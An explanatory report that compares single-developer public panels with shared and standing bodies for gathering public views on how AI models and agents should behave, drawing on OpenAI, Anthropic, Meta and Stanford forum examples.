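# Centralised and distributed public input bodies for AI developers

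## The choice between one body and many panels

AI developers have begun to ask members of the public how AI models should behave. Each developer can convene a panel for its own models, or one national or international body can ask the public once and pass the answer to many developers. The two approaches differ in cost, in whose views reach the models, and in how many models a mistake affects.

Every maker of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user such as booking a trip or ordering groceries, must decide whether the agent has to ask before it makes a payment. Asking prevents wrong purchases, but an agent that needs approval for every step saves the user little effort. According to Futurism's report on the company's announcement, OpenAI's own answer for Operator, an early agent that used a web browser, was that it should seek approval before any significant action, such as submitting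 an order.

Suppose six developers want the public's answer and each convenes its own panel. Each team words the question differently. One team asks about any payment, another about payments above fifty dollars, and another about the first payment to an unfamiliar shop. The teams also recruit different people and brief them differently, so the results are hard to compare. A user who switches agents may find that the new one spends money under a different rule. But a badly framed question misleads only one company, and the other five results may help reveal the mistake.

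If one body asks the question once, the six developers share the cost and receive the same answer, including any error in it. For example, the briefing might describe someone buying shoes, and no participant might think of a blind user for whom each confirmation screen is a chore, or of a rent payment that fails because the approval request came at night. All six agents would then have the same gap, with no other panel's result to reveal it.

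### Terms and methods

Value input means judgements from members of the public about how AI systems should behave, as distinct from technical evidence. Engineers can measure how often an agent buys the wrong thing and how many seconds an approval step takes, but they cannot determine by measurement how many wrong purchases are acceptable in exchange for a faster checkout. Better models do not remove this problem. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that intelligence cannot settle trade-offs between values on which people disagree.

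Public input on values affects a model's conduct mostly through a behaviour document, a developer's written statement of how its models should act. OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, combines hard rules that users cannot override with a larger set of defaults that apply until a user or a business building on the model asks for something else. OpenAI says agents should weigh finishing quickly against avoiding irreversible steps, keeping actions in proportion to the task, and sparing the user bad surprises. A public panel could say how to strike that balance.

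Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec is its constitution for Claude, published on 21 January 2026. The constitution's primary audience is Claude, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, whereas OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for human readers. A recommendation from a shared body would therefore have to be reworded separately for each developer, which leaves room for judgement each time.

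Sortition means choosing participants by lottery so that they resemble the population. Organisers typically invite people at random, then draw from those who accept until the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. The lottery makes it hard for a campaign group to fill the panel with its supporters, but it does less to include people who never answer invitations.

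Deliberative Polling adds a before-and-after measurement. Organisers survey a representative sample, give it balanced briefing materials, let it question experts and talk in small groups, and then survey it again. South Korea used the method in 2017 to ask whether to resume or halt building two nuclear reactors. The organisers surveyed the panel before it had any information, after it had seen presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. A control group that answers the surveys without deliberating helps separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of news during the same period.

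Simulation is not yet a cheap substitute for a panel. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested 498 AI agents per model, built from the Korean participants' first survey answers. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor its later shifts.

### Four arrangements

A developer panel is a public input exercise that one AI developer commissions for its own models. The developer picks the question, pays for the work and decides what to do with the answer. OpenAI did this in 2025 with about 1,000 people.

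A shared forum is a single exercise whose results go to several developers. *People Shaping AI*, by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes one that the lab held in November 2025 with six partner companies and 503 participants from the United States and India.

A standing body is a permanent institution that repeatedly gathers public input on values, with its own staff, rules and budget. Paris, Brussels and Ostbelgien (the German-speaking part of Belgium) have permanent citizens' assemblies of roughly this kind for public policy. A permanent body can return to a question as people's views change. People who have never used an AI agent may want it to ask about every payment, then change their minds after a year of approving each one. Holding repeated forums is not enough to make a standing body. The Stanford lab planned a second forum for 2026 with more companies, but a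 series that depends on partners signing up each year can stop when they lose interest.

A federated network consists of separate national or local panels that use a common method and pool their results. Connected by Data, a non-profit that works on public participation in decisions about data and AI, described a version called "distributed dialogue" in its *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), in which partners hold local discussions within a common framework and a global report brings the findings together. For European AI policy, *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Verhulst and Chwalisz, 2025) suggests a series of national citizens' assemblies on one common question.

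The categories overlap. Connected by Data also describes a global assembly that is part standing body and part network, with a core that organisers choose by lottery and a ring of community assemblies that organise themselves.

### Who convenes, who answers and who decides

Arguments about "one global body" tend to conflate three choices: who convenes the exercise, which public they consult, and how much power the result has. A proposal can centralise one of these without centralising the others.

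Existing frameworks separate some of these elements. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes a democratic process as taking a remit (the question, with its limits) and a constituent population, and producing a decision. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes who participates, which design decisions are open to input, and how input turns into influence. Neither framework has a separate entry for the convener, which is what changes when six companies replace their panels with one body.

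Who convenes a panel, whom it asks and whether developers must follow its decisions are separate choices that can be combined freely. OpenAI convened its panel alone, drew participants from 19 countries and kept the final decision in-house. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that in October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab put proposals from one state's AI law to two groups, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. These requirements settle whom the assembly asks and who convenes it, but leave open whether any developer would have to obey it.

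The number of conveners also does not determine the number of answers, since one body can report several. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants in both countries preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones, and wanted the agent to ask users about their norms instead of guessing from location or language. So a single exercise recommended that agents behave differently for different people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) points to future work on multiple defaults, each reflecting a different set of values. On payments, one body could report that people in one country want an agent to ask before every payment, while people in another want to set their own threshold.

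Separate panels can also reach similar conclusions. The forum's participants were wary of agents in high-stakes medical and financial tasks, but more open to them if the agent had to get approval before finalising an action. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, published by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that runs recurring global consultations on AI, reports on a separate online exercise with more than a thousand people around the world. About eight in ten preferred agents that ask first in high-stakes settings such as handling money, even if that made them slower. The forum's finding is about a condition for accepting agents at all, while the online exercise measured a preference between two designs, but both support having agents ask for approval, as OpenAI had already done with Operator.

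This agreement should impress a developer less than agreement between two unrelated projects would. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* shows that the project developed its questions in close partnership with the Stanford forum. Panels can agree because people agree or because the panels share a questionnaire, and a federated network always has this problem because its panels use a common method.

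### How much power the answer carries

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale, the Democracy Levels, for how far power has passed from a "unilateral authority", such as an AI company, to a democratic process. They based it on the autonomy levels of self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from the driver to the machine. Their running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people.

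| Level | What passes to the democratic process | Rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules itself |
| L1 | Informing: the company consults when it likes, on a remit it chooses | The public process produces recommendations, and the company interprets them when it writes the rules |
| L2 | Specifying: the output takes effect by default | The process produces finished rules, and the company can amend or veto them only by a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand |
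| L3 | Binding: the company has no veto | The rules take effect unless an agreed procedure finds them infeasible |
| L4 | Initiation: a set condition starts a binding process automatically | A trigger such as the planned deployment of a model starts a binding process on the rules |
| L5 | Metagovernance: democratic bodies decide when and how such processes run | Those bodies also control what triggers a revision of the rules, under checks and balances |

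A company can be at different levels for different subjects. It might put its release decisions at L2 and its behaviour document at L4, or accept an L3 result for only two years.

A single body can also operate at two levels. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, operates at L4 when it rules on individual posts, because those rulings bind Meta. Its broader policy opinions are advisory, so Ovadya and colleagues rate them L1. They add that Meta did not design the Board to be democratically representative. Meta's Community Forums do aim for a representative sample, but they only inform the company, so they are also L1.

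This is why an advisory standing body stays at L1 however large it is. A body that consulted 50,000 people in a hundred countries every year and sent its findings to every developer would have an excellent sample, but each developer would still decide what the findings meant and which to adopt. The scale does not count participants, countries or client companies. Those numbers relate to the quality of the process, which Ovadya and colleagues assess separately, under headings such as representation, deliberation and robustness to manipulation.

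A standing body that sets its own calendar and agenda but binds nobody is still best read as L1, because its findings only inform decisions. It doesn't fit the definition exactly, since the company chooses when an L1 process starts and what it covers. It somewhat resembles L4, where processes start automatically, but L4 processes are *binding*, and no level specifically describes a body that sets its own agenda without binding anyone.

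To move the body up to L2, each developer must commit to publishing the grounds for a veto in advance, and to move it up to L3, each must commit to giving up the veto. With six developers, the same report could bind one and only advise another. The body would also have to write differently, because advice can take any form but an L2 output has to be text that a developer can implement directly. Verhulst and Chwalisz point to the 2022 global citizens' assembly on climate, whose declaration consisted of seven one-sentence statements, one of which called on governments and people to affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement. No developer could train a model on statements that general, even if it had made the commitment.

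The same authors object that no global public authority can enforce an assembly's conclusions. This objection is not quite decisive for AI developers, because a company can bind itself by contract or charter without waiting for a world regulator. But an international body's power would then depend on promises that companies chose to make.

More power is not always better, either. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a company that moves up the scale with a poor process may bind itself to a bad decision. Even at L1, published advice lets outsiders compare what the public asked for with what the company did.

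### What to compare

Six criteria matter in choosing between one body and many panels. One is cost, which covers recruiting, briefing and paying participants, and the staff time a developer spends turning an answer into a clause of its behaviour document. Developers that share an exercise split the participant costs, but each still bears its own staff costs.

Consistency is the degree to which different companies' products behave the same way. It is valuable for payments, where a surprise costs money, but much less so for an agent's tone of voice.

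Monoculture occurs when many developers rely on one source, so its errors appear in all their systems. Suppose there are six developers, and any public exercise has a one-in-ten chance of giving a seriously mistaken answer. If they share one exercise, there is a one-in-ten chance that all six adopt the mistake. If each uses its own independent panel, the chance that all six go wrong is one in a million, but the chance that at least one does is about 47 per cent. The expected number of developers in error is 0.6 either way. Separate panels protect against everyone being wrong at once, but only to the extent that the panels are independent. Six panels with the same recruiter and briefing papers would tend to fail together.

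A rule is legitimate if the people who live under it have good reason to accept how it came about. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, sets a minimum for any governance of AI: it must be representative, transparent and accountable. Who convenes a panel also matters, in ways that vary from place to place. The Collective Intelligence Project found that its participants in Asia reported more trust in AI companies and less in government, while those in Europe leaned towards public institutions. People could therefore respond quite differently to the same conclusion depending on whether a company or a public body convened the panel.

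Top-down exclusion happens when whoever sets a body's agenda, membership or method shuts people or questions out. Membership rules and remits can both do this without any ill will. OpenAI's panel, for example, required participants to read English. The 2025 forum's guiding questions were how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them, and neither covers whether a company should build a given agent at all. Bachmann and colleagues put that decision, whether to build a system for a given use, first among the points where the public might have a say. A developer panel can exclude people just as easily, but someone whom one company's panel overlooks may still be heard by another's.

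Independence is the convener's freedom to ask unwelcome questions and publish unwelcome answers. It depends on who pays, who appoints the staff and who can end the arrangement. A panel run by a developer inherently has little independence. A standing body can have more, provided its budget does not depend on the companies whose conduct it asks about.

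## How a developer runs its own panel

A developer that convenes its own panel needs six steps to turn the opinions of hundreds or thousands of people into a change in its model's behaviour: choose the questions, recruit participants, collect their judgements, turn the judgements into rules, review the rules internally, and change the behaviour document or the training. OpenAI published enough about its August 2025 "collective alignment" study for readers to trace the public's influence through each step.

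### Choosing the questions

OpenAI showed its participants prompts (invented requests from a user), each with four possible replies, rather than asking them to read the Model Spec. The team took the prompts' subjects from parts of the Spec that involve contestable values, such as fairness, empathy, erotica and political manipulation, according to *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's follow-up to the study. In one prompt, a user asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. In another, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued.

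Concrete cases suit people who have never thought about AI policy. Few of them have an opinion on a rule such as "Assume an objective point of view", but most can say which of four answers about basic income they would prefer. However, prompts based on the Spec's existing sections are much less likely to reveal a missing rule than a wrong one.

OpenAI also produced the four replies. Its GPT-4o model wrote one, and the team generated the other three to cover a range of realistic opinions on how best to answer. Participants were therefore mostly judging possible behaviour, since only one reply showed what a current product would do.

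### Recruiting and collecting judgements

About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and the rest in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked the four replies to each prompt and explained the ranking, in their native language if they wished. They also rated six ready-made criteria for a good reply, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write their own.

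Participants judged one case at a time, without deliberating or weighing one principle against another. OpenAI concedes, for example, that a participant who ranked an erotic reply highly did so without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot.

The study also gave participants' own ideas a weak position. Hitzig and colleagues later used the criteria to score model replies. Each criterion that a reply satisfies adds

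r × n^(1/4)

to its score, where r is the criterion's average rating and n is the number of people who rated it. They then divide the total by the highest score a reply could achieve. A criterion that 16 people rated gets a multiplier of 2, while one that a single person rated gets a multiplier of 1. Nobody but its author ever saw a criterion that a participant wrote, so n was always 1 for those. With equal average ratings, a ready-made criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as a participant's own. It is reasonable to trust one person's rating less, but a second round in which participants rated each other's suggestions would have removed the handicap.

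### From rankings to rules

To find out where the public disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem before answering, rank the same replies with instructions to apply only the Spec. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

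The 80 per cent figure measures how often people's rankings matched one model's interpretation of the Model Spec, which leaves a lot open. It doesn't measure public support for the Spec. OpenAI points out that the ranker's earlier training included data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training. Running the same model without the Spec would show how much the Spec contributes.

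The team then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed rules. In the automated method, a reasoning model examined the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker's judgments closer to the crowd's. In the other, a researcher read the responses as a whole and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. But a researcher could not read every response if the panel grew from a thousand people to a hundred thousand.

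Neither method included going back to the participants to ask whether a draft rule was what they meant. This omission looks fixable, since 685 of the original participants returned for the follow-up to rank new replies, and reviewing a page of draft rules would have added little work.

### Internal review

OpenAI's staff weighed the proposals against product changes already under way, the company's safety policy, and risks that the data could not reveal. The company said it would be less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority.

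The clearest adopted change concerns political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, gives the old and new wording. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new text allows political content for a broad audience on the same condition, whatever the subject, including a specific politician, party or campaign. It appears in the 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), two months after the study, beside an example in which the model writes a speech on why a certain candidate is the best choice in an election. The change was what OpenAI calls a clarification, where participants want something that the Spec's principles already allow, as opposed to a change of principle.

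OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals that had considerable support. Many participants favoured letting the model tailor political content to particular people or groups, but OwnYourAI says OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individualised political targeting. A large share of participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed with the aim but deferred the change to do more research and product work on safeguards first. Both proposals would have loosened rules that users cannot override, and the October version of the Spec kept both restrictions.

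OpenAI learned little new from the panel's views on erotica. Many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first Model Spec came out in May 2024, and OpenAI was already exploring one.

The political refusal is easier to defend, because a participant who sees one persuasive letter to one voter has no reason to think about the risk of sending a million. But the panel could have considered that risk if someone had explained it. How much political targeting to tolerate in exchange for more useful writing help is a question about values, and OpenAI's staff decided it after asking the public only a narrower question.

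The October Spec also covers indirect expressions of suicidal intent and includes an example in which the model criticises conversion therapy as unscientific. Both passages fit the study's findings, but this is only weak evidence that the panel led to either one, since OpenAI was also revising the document for other reasons at the time.

### From the document to the model

Adding a sentence to a behaviour document does not by itself change a model. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. Training may lag behind the text. A model can also learn the right answer for the wrong reason and then behave differently in a new situation.

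*SpecEval*, a 2025 audit of 16 models from six developers, measured the gap. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the company's own rules 79 per cent of the time on average, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84 per cent against Claude's constitution. GPT-4.1 scored below its average on avoiding political manipulation, a subject close to that of the rule the panel helped to reword. OpenAI's own tests, released in March 2026, show compliance improving from one model to the next.

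The follow-up study is a more direct check because it compares models with what participants asked for. Hitzig and colleagues narrowed the criteria for most prompts to four that were popular and compatible, then scored five models from the GPT-5 family on them. The models generally met about two of the four. An internal version that complies more readily with harmful requests scored lowest.

To test the scores, the team had 982 people rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. When two replies had different scores, an individual participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The scores predicted the crowd's averaged ranking better, putting about three in four pairs in the right order. They are therefore a reasonable guide to the crowd's overall preferences, though a poor one to any individual member's. The follow-up gave OpenAI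 a measuring tool but proposed no further changes to the Model Spec.

### Anthropic's public constitution and its later one

Anthropic had taken a different approach in 2023 by asking the public for the rules themselves. With the Collective Intelligence Project, it invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). The organisers sought a group that roughly matched US adults in age, gender, income and geography. Participants could vote on proposed rules or add their own on Polis, an open-source platform for large online consultations.

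The partners turned the results into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compares this model with one that Anthropic had trained on its own principles. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. This is good evidence that a developer can train on publicly chosen rules without making a model less capable. But very little of the public's text went into a product. In its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic credits the project with one additional principle, on respect for disability rights.

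Anthropic sought feedback on the January 2026 constitution from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Its announcement mentions no public panel. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy. Anthropic expects to consult experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on future versions, and hopes a wider community of outside critics will form.

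The newer document would also be harder for a panel to amend. The earlier constitution was a list of separate principles, so a panel could add any rule that won a vote. The 2026 text explains Anthropic's reasons at length, because the company came to believe that models generalise better from reasons than from bare rules. Someone would have to write the reasoning around a one-line rule from a public vote, and that person would have a lot of influence over its meaning. Any change to the document would affect later models fairly directly, though, because Claude uses the constitution to generate training conversations and rank possible replies.

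### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has run panels for longer and more regularly. Its Community Forums use Deliberative Polling, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has partnered on most of them.

| Forum | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2022 | 257 people in 5 countries | Climate posts that mislead without making a claim that fact-checkers can disprove |
| December 2022 | 6,488 people in 32 countries | Bullying and harassment in virtual reality |
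| October 2023 | 1,545 people in 4 countries | Principles for AI chatbots |
| October 2024 | 887 people in 5 countries | How personal and proactive AI agents should be |
| November 2025 | 319 people in the United States | AI glasses |

In 2023 the organisers recruited each country's sample independently, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) advises treating the event as four separate deliberations. The number of countries can therefore misleadingly suggest a global conversation. Another 1,108 people formed a control group.

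The forums mainly affect product features. Meta says the forum on virtual reality played a direct role in "mute assist", an automatic speech-detection tool that it offers to people who build public virtual worlds. Meta also says the 2023 forum helped its designers choose a more neutral starting personality for AI agents and shaped its approach to chatbots that remember past conversations. Participants favoured this memory as long as users knew about it. These are the company's own accounts, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have made the same decisions anyway.

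The most recent results, published in June, concern glasses with a built-in AI assistant and camera (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). After deliberation, 85.5 per cent of participants wanted the wearer to control when the glasses process their surroundings, with recording only on command, up from 72.5 per cent beforehand. Opposition to glasses that watch constantly and automatically select what to record rose from 54.7 to 72.7 per cent. But participants raised an exception for people with disabilities, who might need the glasses to interpret their surroundings without asking permission each time. A panel that only ranks replies is less likely to produce such an exception, because its members don't hear each other's objections.

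Support for letting governments decide how people use the glasses in public rose from 31.6 to 38.9 per cent, while the share who had no opinion or did not answer fell from 10.6 to 3.2 per cent and the average rating hardly moved. Many people had probably formed an opinion rather than shifted towards regulation. Readers of before-and-after results should check the average and the share of "don't know" answers before concluding that deliberation changed minds.

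### Advantages of running it in-house

A developer can let participants try working software. To find out when people want an agent to ask before paying, it can show them the actual approval screen repeatedly, so that they experience how annoying the requests become. An outside body would need access to the product, and perhaps to unreleased versions. OpenAI's study made only partial use of this advantage, since most of the replies were not ordinary product output and even the GPT-4o replies predated changes to how OpenAI's models handle risky requests.

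The developer's staff also know what they can build. A panel might recommend that an agent ask for approval only when a purchase would surprise the user, and engineers can say whether the model can predict surprise. OpenAI considered such limits during its review, including whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent. The people who wrote the rules were also available to explain what they had meant.

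The third advantage is speed. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, so the researchers who ran the panel could propose changes based on its findings through the normal revision process. New wording on political content was in the published document within two months. A body outside the company would first have to persuade an employee to propose the change.

### Where a developer's control does damage

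The same control lets the company choose the cases and refuse the answer. On the Democracy Levels scale, the panels of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all advisory. Meta looks for topics that are significant, difficult and open to several solutions. These criteria are sensible, but Meta's own teams apply them. In *Who should make decisions regarding governance of a social media platform*, the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that has helped to run the forums, also recommends topics on which there is no clear consensus inside the company. A company that follows this advice will get help with its hard decisions, but it will not ask about a practice that all its managers support and much of the public dislikes, where outside opinion might matter most.

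Screening for English has a less visible effect. People in Mexico or Japan who read English comfortably probably differ from their neighbours in education and income, so a panel can include 19 countries and still represent a fairly narrow group in some of them. One prompt in OpenAI's study comes from a parent who wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The four criteria that Hitzig and colleagues distilled from the responses include affirming that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones and keeping a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions. A panel recruited in Hindi or Swahili might have chosen different rules. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short list often reflects the dominant views in their pool, and they released the full set of criteria so that others could examine the disagreement.

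One company's results are almost impossible to compare with another's. OpenAI's 80 per cent is how often people and a model agreed on the ranking of replies. Meta's 85.5 per cent is the share of Americans who support a statement about glasses. Anthropic collected votes on general rules for a chatbot. Even if all three had asked about the same subject, nobody could tell whether a difference in results came from the public, the method or the product. Publishing the data, as OpenAI did with its rankings, helps outsiders check each study but does not make the studies comparable.

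### The charge of market research

When a company recruits a sample of potential customers, asks what they would like from its products and then decides for itself what to do, it is doing something very like market research. Some readers in the advertising business saw Meta's 2023 forum that way. The MediaPost commentary *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* noted that people became more receptive to chatbots the more they discussed them, and suggested that companies could benefit from teaching consumers about the technology through advertising.

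Later results fit that reading. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab compared ten national samples from 2023 to 2025. In every one, the share of people who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose after deliberation, by 1.1 to 11.8 percentage points. This increase gives a company a commercial reason to hold forums whatever the participants recommend. It does not mean that the briefings were slanted. An advisory committee vetted those for the 2025 forum, and they set out arguments for and against each proposal.

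The developers reply that they are trying to share decisions they should not make alone. Harris, Meta's vice-president of governance, argued in The Hill that the people who use a technology should inform its rules alongside companies and experts. The Behavioural Insights Team goes further, describing the larger objective as "decentralizing governance". OpenAI says that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, and names legitimacy as a key goal of its study.

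The reply defends the method fairly well. Focus groups do not normally hear from competing experts, and companies do not normally publish customers' requests along with their reasons for refusing them. OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political persuasion is also hard to explain as giving customers what they want. But the reply is weak as a claim about power, and "decentralizing" is too strong a word for a process in which Meta chooses the topic and decides what follows. A company could easily welcome the changes that the two companies attribute to their panels, such as clearer wording on political speeches, a moderation tool and chatbots with better memories. A panel that stopped a profitable feature would be much better evidence that the public had gained some control.

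## How one forum serves several developers

In November 2025, six companies put one set of questions to one group of people so their results would be comparable. For this Industry-Wide Forum, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India to deliberate on AI agents.

### Six companies and their reasons

The forum's four original partners were Meta, the payments company PayPal, the software company Oracle, and Cohere, which builds language models for businesses. Microsoft and the delivery company DoorDash joined before the event, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents*.

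The launch announcement, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, describes how the companies would benefit. They would learn what users want from agents, which the lab called improving "product market fit", and gain trust and legitimacy with those users. They would also build relations with each other that could support industry standards. A company can get market knowledge and trust from its own panel. Only the work on standards needs several companies, so it is the fairest test of the shared format.

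PayPal and DoorDash are surprising partners in an exercise on how AI should behave, because other companies' agents will often place the orders. But they can set conditions on those orders. PayPal could refuse to complete any agent's purchase until the account holder confirms it, though it couldn't control how the agent describes the purchase to the user.

The six did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* puts ChatGPT at more than a billion monthly users by June 2026 and Google's Gemini at more than 900 million. A rule that all six partners adopted would change neither product. The Living Library's *Big Tech-Driven Deliberative Projects*, which summarises a paper by Malkin and Alnemr, notes that all three absent companies have commissioned deliberative projects of their own, so they evidently see some use in asking the public.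 A company that can afford its own panel has less to gain from sharing one, and sharing means giving up sole control of the questions, though Meta has both run its own panel and shared one.

### Briefings and discussion

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. The reviewers included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology (an American digital rights group), and academics from Ashoka University and the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur. Some also answered participants' questions as expert panellists.

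The Collective Intelligence Project played an unusually large role. It advised the partners from the start, helped to vet the briefings, and ran its own survey round, whose findings fed into the forum. A blind spot in its thinking about agents could have entered the forum through the survey and survived the vetting, though the other reviewers had a chance to catch it.

Vetting a briefing is also narrower work than choosing the questions. The lab said in its launch announcement that the forum would cover questions "the AI industry is considering while developing AI agents". A reviewer can correct a one-sided account of approval screens, but would find it hard to add a question the industry is not considering, such as whether a delivery company should let agents negotiate pay with its couriers.

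The sessions took place on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which uses software instead of human moderators. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of three earlier events on the platform, describes the usual procedure. Polling firms recruit a representative sample, and participants are paid. The platform randomly assigns them to small, parallel discussion rooms and leads every room through the same agenda. At Meta's forum on AI glasses, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, the platform also helped each group draft questions near the end of its discussion for a panel of experts who disagreed. The Industry-Wide Forum used the same method, Deliberative Polling.

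Automated moderation suits a shared forum because participants in both countries go through the same procedure. But a badly worded agenda item also reaches every room, and no human moderator is there to notice that people have misunderstood it.

### What participants wanted

Meta reports that participants wanted the final say over high-stakes actions and consistently prioritised knowing when they were dealing with an agent. They supported agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks, and were more willing to allow medical and financial tasks if the agent also protected their privacy. The discussions suggested that the public needs to better understand what agents can do.

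The lab's announcement and Meta's summary describe these results in words, without giving the share of participants who held a view before and after deliberation or mentioning a control group. A developer would need those figures from the lab's results report before turning a finding into a rule. For example, "participants were open to this with safeguards" would be true whether support for agents that pay after getting approval had risen from 35 to 65 per cent or from 63 to 65 per cent. In the first case, the briefings or the discussion would probably have persuaded people, and customers who had experienced neither might still object. In the second, the rule would match what people already thought.

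A control group would help too. One of the three events in *Beyond Polarization* had none, which limited the conclusions about that event.

Broad wording also lets the six companies interpret the same finding differently. Telling people when they are interacting with an agent could mean that a shop's automated assistant must identify itself to customers. It could also mean that a customer's booking agent must identify itself to the restaurant worker who answers the phone. DoorDash and Microsoft could each adopt the finding sincerely and still write different rules, losing much of the consistency that a shared exercise offers.

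### What the companies did afterwards

In their statements through the lab and on Meta's site, the companies do not name any product or policy that changed because of the forum. Meta updated its summary in March 2026, four months after the event. It lists the findings there and says it hopes the forum can be a "blueprint" for further collaboration. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results underlined the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, on which the company already focused. PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft made their statements before the deliberation began, to explain why they were joining. All three of the lab's announcements name Oracle, but none quotes anyone from the company.

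Single-company panels have a better record than this. OpenAI published new wording within two months of its study, and Meta says its own forums led to particular features. The forum's advice may partly explain the difference. Its main recommendation was approval before an important action, which was already a feature of OpenAI's Operator, so a company could agree and change nothing.

The forum's terms also required little of its partners. The lab promised to publish the findings and hold public webinars about them, but its announcements mention no promise by the companies to publish a response. Adding one would take little effort. Each partner could state within six months which findings it had adopted, which it had rejected, and why. Readers could then compare six partners' answers to the same recommendation, which they can't do when each developer runs its own panel.

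The results may still reach products through common guidelines. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a framework for trustworthy agents, lists the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's forums in North America and India as one of its streams of work, expected to guide both technical design and policy. The lab planned to produce guidelines and industry-wide recommendations through an invitation-only symposium on 27 July 2026. Its call for papers, *Understanding AI Adoption*, invited submissions from industry leaders, researchers, technologists, policymakers and practitioners. The public gave opinions first, but apparently had no part in the later stage, where experts turn those opinions into guidelines. The symposium was also about the obstacles people face in adopting AI, a framing that makes a participant's reluctance look like something to overcome.

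Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said a second forum in 2026 would include more companies and cover a wider range of questions. The lab's symposium page that summer listed only the 2025 forum, and by early December there was no public sign that another had taken place.

### Global Dialogues as a second shared source

The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues serve several developers without any of them having to join. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* describes the dataset as open to anyone. The project launched the series at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 and ran six rounds that year, with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries, according to its *Democracy and AI*. People take part online through Remesh, a platform for large group conversations, and AI systems help to facilitate and translate. The project analyses the answers for majority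 opinions, minority concerns, and "bridging" positions, which win agreement from groups that usually disagree.

The project says Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, and the British and American AI Safety Institutes used its results to test their own assumptions and to decide what to evaluate in AI systems. It says governments in Asia, Europe and Africa have also used the findings in advisory reports and procurement plans. It does not say what any of these users changed as a result.

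In the sixth round, on agents, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 94 per cent of people who use AI daily at work wanted a person to step in when it makes an error, and three-quarters considered automatic refunds for its financial mistakes very important. An agent whose mistakes are easy to reverse may not need to ask for approval of payments so often. A forum that discussed approval and refunds together could find out how far people would accept one in place of the other.

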